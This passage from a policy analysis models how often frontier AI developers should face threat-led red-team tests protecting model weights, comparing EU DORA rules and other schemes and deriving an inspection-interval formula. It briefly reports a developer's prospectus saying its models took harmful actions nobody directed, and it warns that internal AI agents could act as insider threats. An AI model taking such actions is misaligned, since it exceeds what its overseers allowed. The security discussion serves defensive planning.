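*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines a similar problem for outside specialists who evaluate how models behave. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the paper with support from Google. The risks it lists include model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. Its remedies include giving outsiders only the access they need, for a limited time. These remedies apply only partly to red teams, because RAND wants an SL3 red team to receive any access it asks for if this helps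 to test another part of the system. The developer can still set an end date, record what the testers do and use a dummy file in place of the weights.

The testers may also learn about the developer's unpublished methods and remember them after the test. There are few frontier developers and few elite red teams, so the same people may soon be working for a competitor. A contract can forbid them to share what they learned, but a breach would be hard to prove.

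Real attackers can use an open attack path while a test is still running. CISA's red team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update. During the assessment, CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw. A responsible developer that learned of a working route to its weights would close it at once, even if that made the test less realistic, and give the testers another way to continue. This would lengthen the test.

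The red team's own security could be the most difficult expense. From SL3 upwards, RAND expects any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, and at SL4 the developer's security team has about 100 people. A specialist company that sends ten testers is unlikely to have a security team that large, so the testers would probably have to work on the developer's premises, use the developer's computers and leave their notes and the final report there.

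## Why do financial firms test every three years?

EU law requires a threat-led test at least every three years unless the authority decides otherwise. Neither DORA's drafters, when they compared policy options, nor the European Commission, in its later detailed rules, explained why they chose three years rather than two or four. The record does suggest why few regulators would want a full test every year. Each test can take more than a year, puts live systems at risk and ties up scarce specialists. Firms also run cheaper tests in between.

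### The rule and the reasons on record

Article 26(1) of DORA requires the selected firms to carry out threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years. Where necessary, the authority may ask a firm to test more or less often, based on its risk profile and operational circumstances. The paragraph gives no examples, but presumably a bank that had just suffered a serious breach might have to test again after eighteen months, while one in the middle of a merger might be allowed to wait four years.

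The public consultation before DORA, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020, produced no agreement on frequency. Many respondents wanted a test every year, and about as many preferred every two or three years. Many others thought no single interval could suit every firm. Those who warned against frequent testing pointed out that tests are expensive, take months and need many people inside and outside the firm. Some also worried that fixing a frequency in law would make it harder for firms and authorities to switch to newer methods.

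One respondent suggested, as a compromise, a yearly in-house red team test and, every three years, a test by outsiders under a regulator's supervision. The final law is similar, although it doesn't require a firm's yearly testing to include a red team. The drafters may not have taken the idea from this reply.

The drafters compared options for which firms should have to test and whether countries should accept each other's results, but not for how often firms should test. They estimated that one test at each of about 100 additional firms would cost €25 million to €50 million in total. Testing every three years spreads this to roughly €8 million to €17 million a year, whereas yearly tests would cost the full amount every year. The drafters didn't cite this difference as a reason for the longer interval.

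The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the tests. In its preamble, the Commission justifies several other numbers by experience with the ECB's TIBER-EU scheme, including the twelve-week minimum for the attack and the advice to assign at least two test managers to each test. It gives no reason for the three-year interval, probably because DORA had already fixed it. It does say that the tests should be limited to firms where they are justified, because they are complex and risky. The same reasoning would also support testing those firms less often, but the Commission doesn't draw that conclusion.

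Slides on DORA from PwC's Swiss firm link the interval to the complexity of the tests and the effort they involve. This is a consultancy's reading of the law, and it explains only why firms don't have to test every year. The law also forbids them to wait five years, and that limit must come from a judgement about how quickly a firm's systems and its attackers change. These documents contain no explicit statement of that judgement by EU officials.

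### What stops firms from testing every year

The length of a test is the most obvious obstacle to testing more often. A firm that uses all the time allowed needs fourteen or fifteen months, so on a yearly cycle it would have to start preparing for the next test before finishing the last one. A two-year cycle would leave nine or ten months between tests, and a three-year cycle leaves about twenty-one.

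The firm needs some of that time for repairs. Its repair plan must give an expected completion date for each remedy, but the European Commission sets no deadline for the repairs. Resetting passwords might take a few days, while replacing an old payment system could take two years. If the firm hadn't yet closed the route the first red team used, the next team might use it again. The firm would then have spent another €441,000, the price in the earlier worked example, to find a weakness it already knew about.

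A test can take longer than fifteen months because the rules set no deadline for the authority's reviews. The authority has to approve the firm's initial plan, control team, scope, threat intelligence report and plan of attack, and later check the final reports. But preparation could take less than the six-month maximum, since a firm that had tested recently could reuse some of its contracts and paperwork. If it prepared in two months, the whole process would take ten or eleven months. A yearly test would still be very awkward, but a test every two years looks quite feasible.

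Testing three times as often would also create roughly three times as many chances for an accident on live systems. The Commission lists crashes, damage and lost data among the risks but doesn't say how often they happen, so it's hard to know how much weight to give them.

Frequent tests might also be harder to keep secret. If a firm tested every year, its analysts might start to suspect the red team whenever they saw something odd. This could make them more careful, but it could also lead them to mistake a real intruder for the red team. This is a plausible reason for the three-year interval, though no regulator seems to have given it.

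### Are there enough people?

The authority needs trained staff for every test. It must appoint a test manager and at least one alternate, and take part in every phase. The Commission also strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during the test, unless the authority lacks the staff or expertise to separate the roles.

For illustration, suppose that 200 firms have to test, roughly the number that DORA's drafters considered significant. With a test every three years, about 67 would start each year, and if each took fourteen months, about 78 would be in progress at any time. If every test had two managers who each spent one day a week on it, the EU would need about 31 full-time staff, compared with about 93 for yearly tests.

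Neither number is large for the whole EU. The banking supervisors' economic stress tests, which examine on paper how banks would cope with a recession or market crash, take place every two years and involve the equivalent of at least 250 full-time staff. But test managers need unusual skills, and the work falls on separate national authorities. Four or five tests at once could overwhelm an authority with two qualified people, even if another country had staff to spare.

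Qualified red teams may also be scarce. The manager of an outside team must have at least five years' experience, and the team must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. At 180 working days per test, 200 firms would need about 55 full-time testers on a three-year cycle, or about 165 on a yearly one. The Commission expects that firms will sometimes be unable to find providers who meet all the criteria, and in exceptional cases it lets them hire less qualified ones if they take measures against the added risk. It doesn't estimate how many qualified testers exist, so a shortage is a reasonable worry but not an established limit on testing.

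Some firms can use their own staff as testers if the authority agrees, which saves on outside fees. DORA requires outside testers for only one test in three, and a team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. A firm that tested every three years could therefore go nine years between tests by a fully independent red team, though the threat intelligence must come from outside the firm every time.

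Cost is a weak reason for the largest banks to wait three years between tests. A test costing €441,000 works out at €147,000 a year on a three-year cycle, so testing every year would add €294,000 a year. That is about 0.1 per cent of the average of €275 million a year that four of the biggest EU banks planned to spend on cyber security. The extra cost would matter more to a smaller exchange or payment company, and the law sets the same default interval for all of them.

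### What firms test in between

According to *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, firms have to test critical systems and services at least once a year. They also have to run further tests when they make larger changes to their technology, upgrade it or have an incident. Firms that the authorities classify as critical also undergo a threat-led test every three years.

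A bank that finished a threat-led test in 2026 might therefore test its payment system in 2027 and 2028, and run another test when it moved its customer records to a new cloud supplier. That test could reveal a flaw in the supplier's settings within weeks of the move, long before the next threat-led test, which would follow by 2029.

The smaller tests vary a lot. Respondents to the EU consultation said useful methods included vulnerability scans, source code reviews, physical security checks and penetration tests. Some suggested a scan every quarter and a penetration test every year or after a significant change. The FMA doesn't recommend a particular technical standard, because DORA doesn't name one. Two banks could both meet the yearly requirement even if one hired skilled testers for a month and the other ran a much lighter test.

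Even a good yearly test can miss an attack path that runs through several systems. Suppose a bank outsources its help desk. Tests of the new telephone system and the password system might find no flaws, but a caller with a convincing story could still persuade the new staff to reset a director's password. A red team would probably try this, but the next red-team test might be two years away.

The yearly tests therefore fill only part of the gap. After a major change, the firm has to test what it changed but doesn't automatically have to repeat the full simulated attack. The authority can ask for the next one sooner, and whether it does depends on how well it knows the firm and how many test managers it has available.

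### How other schemes set the interval

US nuclear power plants also undergo mock armed attacks every three years, in which a trained team tries to reach and sabotage equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Congress made these exercises mandatory in 2005. Like threat-led tests, they use skilled attackers against a real site, but the guards know about the exercise in advance, partly so that nobody fires live ammunition at the mock attackers.

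FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, have testing cycles shorter than three years, but most of their routine tests are narrower than a simulated attack on a whole organisation.

| Scheme | What it covers | Usual interval | What can lead to extra testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA threat-led test | Selected EU financial firms | At least every three years | A request from the authority |
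| CBEST | UK banks and market infrastructures | Supervisors decide | A serious incident, or the firm's own request |
| Mock armed attacks | US nuclear power plants | At least every three years, plus yearly exercises run by the plant | Poor performance |
| FedRAMP assessment | Cloud services used by US federal agencies | Every year | A significant change to the service |
| PCI DSS penetration test | Companies that handle payment card data | Every year, with scans every three months | A significant change to systems |

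The expensive exercises tend to happen every three years and the cheaper ones every year. This is consistent with cost and effort determining the interval, but it is weak evidence that three years is the right number, since legislators may have picked a familiar figure. Nuclear plants and EU financial firms also have yearly exercises or tests between the larger ones, so neither scheme relies on the three-year test alone. A regulator can also do without a fixed interval, as in CBEST, but this makes the next test harder for a firm to predict and budget for.

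Recent changes have mostly left these intervals alone. The last new requirements of PCI DSS version 4 became mandatory in March 2025, and the yearly penetration test stayed. In 2025, FedRAMP began trying out a new route called 20x, which relies more on continuous automated checks. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to remove unnecessary burdens from its security rules for reactors, though the regulator can't abolish a minimum that Congress set.

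The EU's detailed rules for DORA's tests took effect in July 2025. A firm that was notified that month and took all the time allowed at each stage would not finish its test until autumn 2026. Nobody will know until about 2029 what a second round of tests finds, or whether firms that waited the full three years left serious weaknesses open in the meantime.

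## How much changes at an AI developer in three years?

In three years, a frontier developer may release about forty models, place its weights on several other companies' computers and face attackers with much better tools. New models alone make an old test result only slightly less informative. New infrastructure has a much larger effect because the red team never attacked it. Stronger attackers may also succeed where the red team failed. If the weights become more valuable, the test's findings remain just as accurate, but the developer may attract attackers the red team never tried to imitate.

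Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest developer to follow. It publishes dated release notes, and on 26 October it filed a prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for a planned stock market listing. It is growing unusually fast, so other developers may change less.

### New models on old systems

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list 14 dates on which the company launched a model in the year to 10 November 2026, from Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. That is one launch about every 27 days. At that pace, there would be 42 in three years.

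The launches introduced 17 model names but fewer different models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic also launched two other Fable and Mythos pairs. Some of the rest were modest upgrades. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all came out within about six months.

Competitors also advance quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into one capability index. The lead on this index changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But the index measures what models can do, so a new leader isn't evidence that its developer's network has changed.

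A new model may not open a new attack path, because its weights are just another file. Suppose a red team in 2025 reached the weight store through the help desk and a forgotten server. If the developer stores its 2026 model there and gives the same people access, the same route leads to the new model. If the developer closed that route after the test, the fix protects the new model too.

There are exceptions, such as adding a smaller model, which is easier to smuggle out. A developer might cap outgoing data at 5 per cent of a large model's size per year, as in RAND's SL4 design, and later add a model a tenth of the size. Smuggling out a full copy of the small model would then take two years instead of the twenty needed for the large one, even if the store and its cables had not changed since the test.

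New product features can matter more than new models. In April 2026 Anthropic began running Claude for customers as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. In May it offered a way to connect Claude to machines inside customers' private networks. Both features gave outsiders new ways to send instructions or data to Anthropic's systems, and either could have opened an attack path that no earlier test covered. Neither was released on the same day as a model, so a regulator that counted only model launches would miss both.

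Old models also remain worth stealing. Anthropic retired seven models from its own service during the year but still lets researchers apply to use most of them, so it must have kept those models' weights. Each launch therefore tends to increase the number of models whose weights need protecting.

### A more valuable target

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how frontier developers should protect the models they use internally, argues that a stolen model could now speed up hacking campaigns and might before long help someone start a pandemic. It also points out that the most dangerous models may never be released. Developers keep versions that a thief might prefer to the public one: some without safeguards, for research, some trained to misbehave so that developers can study the behaviour, and some with extra training in dangerous subjects to find out the worst a model could do.

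A more valuable model can attract more capable attackers even if the developer's defences stay the same. A test that imitated a criminal syndicate (OC3) may still correctly describe the developer's chances against one, but an intelligence agency may since have decided that the weights justify an OC4 operation. The essay rates frontier developers' security at about SL3, which should stop criminals but not states, though it gives little evidence for this rating. It recommends protection against OC4 attackers as a minimum for the riskiest internal models.

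A stolen model can also lose value. If the best model leads for only seven weeks, a competitor that steals it will soon have the second best. But a thief who wants to break into hospitals doesn't need the best model. A model that can do this in 2026 will still work in 2028 against any hospital that hasn't improved its defences.

### New hosts, chips and staff

Infrastructure changes more slowly than models, but each change can do more to outdate an old test result. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, according to the newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By August 2025, Anthropic was offering its models through both Amazon's and Google's clouds, and it added hosts quickly over the following year or so.

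*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of deals with the rocket and AI company SpaceX and a new data centre programme called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds dates for the main contracts. The following history combines both articles with the release notes.

| Date | Change | Source |
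|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Microsoft's cloud starts offering Claude | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | A contract for Google's chips starts, running to 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2026 | A contract with Amazon starts, running to 2036 | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2026 | Anthropic signs the first of several deals to use SpaceX's Nvidia chips | Forlini |
| May 2026 | Anthropic opens a service that it runs itself but customers reach through Amazon's cloud | Anthropic |
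| About 30 September 2026 | Anthropic starts signing leases for Anthropic Direct | Forlini |
| October 2026 | Anthropic opens a similar service through Google's cloud | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | A computing contract with Microsoft starts, running to 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
| December 2026 (expected) | SpaceX's full capacity becomes available | Tom's Hardware |
| 2027 (expected) | The first AMD chips arrive, along with more Google-designed chips leased from Broadcom | Tom's Hardware |

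A threat-led test that ended in October 2025 would predate everything listed in this table. On a three-year cycle, the next test would not be due until October 2028.

A new host matters because it has its own administrators, guards, network and settings. A red team that made no progress at Amazon in 2025 learned almost nothing about a SpaceX site in Memphis. Even a defence that passed its test has to be set up again at the new host. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic limits outgoing data through its network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for hardware limits. Someone has to configure a network limit correctly at every site, and a test of one site can't show that the next is configured correctly.

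The risk grows with each new host. If each untested host had a 5 per cent chance of having an unnoticed route to the weights, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one of three new hosts had such a route. A clean test result at the old hosts would not change that figure.

Some rows probably matter less than others. A new contract with Amazon may mostly add more of the same machines with the same security settings. A contract's start date also doesn't show when, or whether, the weights of the most capable model reached a site. The SpaceX deals and Anthropic Direct look like larger changes because they bring in new companies. Despite its name, Anthropic Direct will rely on outside partners to find the buildings and power and run the data centres. Their staff would become potential targets for spies.

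A developer can also lose a host between tests. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their hosting arrangement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would then have to move its work elsewhere and make sure no copy of its weights remained with SpaceX, possibly years before the next full test.

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It spent years building software that decides which work runs on which chips at which cloud company. This software is an obvious target, because an intruder who controlled it might be able to reach models at several cloud companies at once. A red team would have to examine the software's design to find out whether that is possible, since testing each cloud company separately could miss a weakness of this kind.

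Anthropic's hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. Forlini reports a warning in the prospectus that the three companies could learn about Anthropic's business and computing needs.

Staff growth matters too, because an old test can't show how people hired since then would respond to a deceptive email. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). But under RAND's SL3 measures, no more than 20 people can copy the weights, however large the company becomes. Hiring 1,000 salespeople would therefore give an intruder more ways into the office network without necessarily making the weights easier to reach from there.

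### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's software also changes faster than it used to. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic had put Claude's share of merged code at over 80 per cent in May. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

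More code means more chances to introduce a weakness. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-written code can speed up the spread of vulnerable software. If Claude's code had as many serious flaws per line as the engineers' code of 2024, each engineer would now introduce 45 times as many. For the number of serious flaws per engineer to stay the same, the rate per line would have to fall to about 2 per cent of its 2024 level.

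This arithmetic probably exaggerates the problem. Much of the extra code may belong to experiments that run once and never touch the weight store. Claude can also review code and find flaws that a tired engineer would miss. Anthropic published these figures itself, when it was trying to impress investors with its productivity. The figures are still a good reason to doubt a three-year-old source code review, since the reviewers may have read only a small part of the code now running.

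Internal agents change the risk in a different way, because they need access to the company's systems to do their work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes internal models that can reach the infrastructure for training and releasing other models, and warns that such a model could become an insider threat. According to Mint, Anthropic also says in its prospectus that its models have taken harmful actions nobody directed. A red team that played a disloyal employee in 2023 would not have tested what an agent with similar access could do, or what an outsider could do by tricking that agent.

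Spending is a poor measure of how much work these agents do. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, but that total doesn't separate out the agents. The number of agents that can open the weight store would be more useful for security.

### Stronger attackers

An old test can become less informative even if the developer changes nothing. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a simulation called The Last Ones that measures how much of a long attack on a company's network AI models can complete. To steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software.

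The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and a model gets credit for each milestone it reaches. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses the results to study how models perform when they can work for longer. It describes five separate runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens each. The model acts as an agent with a standard set of hacking tools. When its record of the attack grows too long, the software condenses it so that the model can continue.

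A small gain in reliability makes long attacks much more likely to succeed. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the 32 steps, and one failure ended the attempt, it would finish about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it would finish 19 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent. Real attackers can often retry a step, so these figures understate their chances, but they show how modest improvements could make a route practical after a red team had given up on it.

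The price is also low. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, so 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000. RAND gives a professional hacker (OC2) a budget of up to $10,000, which would cover at least two such runs. Fable 5.2's safeguards should block most requests of this kind, but an attacker could remove the safeguards from a stolen model by retraining it.

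The simulation is a long way from a real theft of weights. The network consists of virtual machines, and the steps are technical, so a model doesn't have to deceive people. Stealing records from a database is also easier to hide than copying terabytes of weights past a limit on outgoing data. The results are imprecise too, because with five runs per model, one that would succeed 45 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all five.

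David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that the industry was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He also said his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells continuous AI red teaming, so he gains if customers distrust the existing tests, but both points are plausible because a simulation can become too easy for the best models without resembling a real company.

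Other evidence suggests that attackers are improving quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, where they previously doubled every eight. Doubling every four months for three years gives a 512-fold increase, compared with about 23-fold at the earlier rate. The trend is short and may not last three years, and higher benchmark scores don't translate directly into break-ins. But a developer can hardly assume that attackers in 2029 will be about as good as those its red team imitated in 2026.

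The essay also says that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a working attack on it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If this is even roughly right, a test finding can become more worrying with age. A red team in 2022 might reasonably have praised a developer for installing urgent updates within two weeks, but today an attacker could use most of that time to break in.

Stronger attackers mainly make favourable test results less reliable. Better tools might now reveal a route to the weights that the red team missed, but any route the team did find is still as useful a finding as before if the developer never closed it.

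### What changes more slowly

Much of what a red team attacks stays the same when a developer releases a new model. Companies rarely replace their whole login system, and employees are no more suspicious of a convincing phone call after a release than before it. A weakness in these areas can last through many releases, and a test that finds one early is more useful than a check of every new model.

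Anthropic's lapses in 2026 fit this argument. In March, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model earlier than planned. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The essay doesn't mention any theft of weights.

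It adds that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. A red team that year could have looked for careless settings and contractors with too much access, just as one could today. These incidents show that familiar kinds of mistake keep happening, but not how long any particular mistake had gone unnoticed.

CISA's test of a federal agency is better evidence of that, since the red team found passwords that nobody had changed for more than eight years. At its current pace, Anthropic would launch more than a hundred models in that time. A young AI company should have fewer forgotten passwords than a government agency, though it may create new ones faster. PwC Luxembourg's list of recurring problems, such as gaps in monitoring, is weaker evidence because it compares different firms rather than the same firm at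 different times. The most convincing evidence would come from testing one developer twice and counting how many of the first team's findings the second team could still use.

Companies also tend to keep old methods of access when they add safer ones. In July 2026 Anthropic started letting customers choose an expiry date when they create an API key, the password that a program uses to reach Claude. Existing keys were unaffected. Anthropic may treat its own staff's keys more strictly, but any large organisation is tempted to avoid breaking what already works.

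Developers may even change hosts less often in future. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs to 2036, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a filing by the data centre company TeraWulf that records a 20-year lease in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Once the buildings are running, their walls, doors and power supplies should change little between tests, though the chips and software inside will change sooner.

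But an attack path can combine old and new parts. An employee's password from 2023 might be harmless while it opens only an old file server, but become dangerous when someone connects that server to a new data centre in 2027. As with the bank's outsourced help desk, a test of the new part alone might miss the path.

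## How often should an AI developer be tested?

By a rough calculation, a frontier developer worried about theft by states should have a full threat-led test about once a year, with shorter retests after certain changes. The calculation weighs the price of testing against the losses from attack paths that stay open between tests. Its inputs are mostly guesses, but it shows which of them matter, and fast repairs matter more than extra tests.

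### The best interval

Suppose new attack paths to the model weights appear at an average rate of λ a year. An attacker uses each open path with probability h per year, causing a loss L. A full test costs C. Assume for now that every test finds all the open paths and that the developer closes them immediately.

If the developer tests every τ years, a path that appears just after a test stays open for almost the whole interval, and one that appears just before the next test stays open for hardly any of it. The average is τ/2, so each path causes an expected loss of hLτ/2. Multiplying this by the λ paths that appear each year, and adding the yearly price of testing, gives

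yearly cost = C/τ + λhLτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

τ = √(2C/(λhL))

Because of the square root, a developer should be tested half as often if the test costs four times as much, and twice as often if the loss is four times as large. The table gives three illustrative cases.

| Case | C | λ | h | L | Best interval | Yearly cost |
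|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $0.5m | 1 | 1% | $11.1m | 3 years | $0.3m |
| AI developer, bank-style test | $0.5m | 2 | 1% | $1bn | 2.7 months | $4.5m |
| AI developer, state-level test | $3.4m | 2 | 1% | $1bn | 7 months | $11.7m |

The bank's loss of $11.1 million is the figure that makes three years the best interval. A regulator would have to believe the loss was that large to justify the interval on this basis, but the figure is not evidence that any regulator did. The $1 billion for a stolen frontier model is a round number, and the $3.4 million is the illustrative red team fee for a test against a state attacker.

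The formula is well established. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, derives it for equipment whose failures stay hidden until somebody checks, such as standby generators and stored missiles. The formula also matches a classic one for how often a shop should reorder stock.

Real tests miss some paths, however. If each test finds a given path with probability p, the path is open for an average of τ/2 before its first test, and an average of 1/p − 1 tests miss it before one finds it. It therefore stays open for τ(1/p − 1/2) on average. With p = 0.5, that is three times as long as with a perfect test, and the best interval for the state-level test falls from 7 months to 4.

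Even 0.5 may be too high. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten professionals each spent up to ten hours attacking the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 flaws, but each found only about seven on average, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. A red team with eight months should do far better, and a single flaw isn't a complete attack path. Still, with so little overlap, a second team would probably find things the first had missed.

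The calculation with p also assumes that every test has an independent chance of finding each path, but a red team may have blind spots. If it always found half of the paths and never the other half, testing more often would not uncover the second half, and the best interval for the state-level test would lengthen to 10 months. The developer would do better to buy a different kind of test. Gekker and colleagues suggest mechanisms to ensure that attack strategies vary between elite exercises, which should reduce this problem.

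### Guesswork and a forgiving formula

Nobody knows h, the annual chance of a theft through any one open path. If it were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the best interval for the state-level test would be 22 months, and if it were 10 per cent, about 2 months. A record with no known thefts doesn't narrow the range much, because a developer with two open paths at all times and an h of 10 per cent would still have about a 35 per cent chance of going five years without a theft, and it might not notice one that did happen.

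L is just as uncertain and has the same effect on the answer. It also depends on whose losses count. A developer that considered only its own losses would use a smaller L than a regulator that included harm to the public, so it would test less often.

The other two unknowns, λ and p, are easier to measure. Suppose two red teams work separately and each finds six paths, three of which both teams found. Each team found half of what the other found, so p is about 0.5 and there were probably about 12 paths in total. Repeating the exercise a year later would show how many paths were new. If both teams had the same blind spots, though, this method would overestimate p.

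The total cost changes slowly near the best interval. Testing twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises it by only 25 per cent. *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (Baker, 1990) gives an exact solution for a machine that earns $1,000 a day, has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to repair. Inspecting it every 4.66 days is best and yields an average profit of $906 a day, but inspecting every ten days still yields $894. The square-root formula gives a close approximation of the best interval, 4.47 days.

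For the state-level test, fees and expected losses total $13.4 million a year with yearly testing, compared with $11.7 million at the ideal interval of seven months. That difference is too small to matter much when the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. Testing only every three years raises the total to $31.1 million a year, which is a large enough increase to matter.

### Repairs, delays and other checks

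The least realistic assumption is that the developer closes every path immediately. If repairs take six months, every path stays open six months longer, however often the developer tests. The best interval therefore doesn't change, but the expected loss in the state-level case rises by $10 million a year. Cutting the repair time to one month would save $8.3 million of that, whereas moving from yearly tests to the ideal interval would save only $1.7 million. If repairs took two or four weeks, the deadlines that Gekker and colleagues offer as examples, the delay would cost about $0.8 million or $1.5 million a year, respectively.

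The length of a test also limits how often it can be repeated. The $3.4 million pays for eight months of attack, so a developer that started a new test every seven months would always have at least one under way. An interval of 2.7 months would require several red teams working at once. Even a yearly cycle leaves only four months for preparation, the joint replay and the start of repairs, so the authority would have to set shorter deadlines than financial firms have. It could make those deadlines easier to meet by letting the red team report serious findings during the attack.

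The developer's own staff and cheaper tests will also find some attack paths. If they took an average of a year to find each one, the best interval for the state-level test would lengthen from 7 months to 9. If they took only three months, the $3.4 million test would cost more than it saved at any interval. This is a reason to pay for good ordinary security first. But ordinary checks tend to miss long attack paths that run through several systems, and red teams are meant to find those.

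### When one path is enough

The formula adds up the danger from every open path, but a thief who has one path to the weights may gain little from a second. *Inspection Policies* treats a machine as either working or broken, so a further fault makes no difference. If the danger to the weights likewise stayed at 1 per cent a year however many paths were open, the best interval for the state-level test would be 14 months, and a test costing more than $5 million would not be worth buying. The real danger probably lies between these two cases, since different attackers may find different paths.

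Malinowski (2021), in *Optimal Maintenance Policy for a Technical System Subject to Hidden Faults*, also examines when inspection is worth paying for. In his example, a gas tank develops an unnoticed leak, and a spark later causes an explosion. He derives conditions under which regular inspections cost less than waiting for the explosion and replacing the tank. An open attack path is like the leak, and an attacker is like the spark. The analogy doesn't hold after the explosion, because a developer can't make stolen information secret again.

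Attackers, unlike sparks, also plan ahead. Pham and Cid, in *Are We Compromised?*, model a stealthy attacker and a defender who each pay to seize control of a computer system. Either side can first pay for a check that reveals who is in control. A player who moves at regular intervals never does worse by checking first, provided the check costs no more than a quarter as much as retaking control. When both sides use such checks, no pair of schedules is stable, because at least one side can always do better by changing how often it checks. A test authority should therefore adjust the interval as it learns about real attacks. It also makes sense to keep the starting date secret, even if the law fixes a maximum interval.

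The game assumes that the defender can always regain control by paying to reset the system. This is an important limitation for AI developers, because a reset doesn't bring back stolen weights. Checking for intruders is still useful, since copying terabytes takes time and the theft might be caught before it finishes, but it doesn't replace closing the attack path before an intruder uses it.

Böhme and Moore (2010) consider whether it can be rational to let some attacks succeed and strengthen the defences afterwards. This is often sensible for card fraud, because each loss is small and the bank learns from it where to spend its money. But a frontier developer might lose its most valuable asset before it learns which defences to strengthen.

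A penetration test also shows the developer which defence is weakest, a benefit the interval formula leaves out. The developer can then spend the rest of its security budget there instead of spreading it evenly. In economic models of this choice, testing nearly always makes each dollar of security spending more effective, and a firm that starts testing should continue until it reaches a secure state. A developer that keeps adding hosts never stays in that state for long, so it should test regularly, though the models don't specify how often.

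### Five possible schedules

The table below applies the state-level figures to five schedules. It assumes perfect tests, immediate repairs and four major releases a year. It also assumes that four targeted retests a year, each using 100 tester-days at $2,000 a day, together catch half of all new attack paths as soon as they appear.

| Schedule | Fees and expected losses per year | What it misses |
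|---|---|---|
| Full test every three years | $31.1m | Paths that open soon after a test and stay open for years |
| Full test every year | $13.4m | New hosts and other large changes in the months before the next test |
| Full test before each major release | $16.1m | Changes between releases, and models that the developer never releases |
| Targeted retests after defined changes, with no full tests | $15.8m over the first three years, then rising | Gradual neglect, and paths through systems that nobody thought to retest |
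| Full test every one to three years, with targeted retests | $9.2m (yearly) to $16.9m (every three years) | Changes that trigger no retest, until the next full test |

Testing every three years costs only $1.1 million a year in fees, but its total cost is the highest in the table once expected losses are included. This schedule would suit a developer whose systems rarely changed or whose weights were worth much less than $1 billion.

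A major release is a better time to check how a model behaves than to test the developer's security. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces a capable model, which may be months before the launch. A developer with four major releases a year also couldn't fit an eight-month test before each one, and it could avoid some tests by describing a major release as a minor one. Testing before each major release would, however, give the developer a strong reason to cooperate and make repairs quickly, because it wants to launch.

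Retests alone are cheap and deal with new weaknesses early. However, nobody would look for the attack paths that arise without any notable change, such as an old password that an employee never deleted. In the model, these paths accumulate indefinitely, so the cost keeps rising.

Combining full tests with retests gives the best result, though this depends largely on the assumption that retests catch half of the new paths. With yearly full tests, retests would still pay for themselves if they caught only 8 per cent of new paths. Retests also make longer intervals between full tests more reasonable. A full test every two years with retests costs $12.5 million a year, slightly less than yearly full tests without them.

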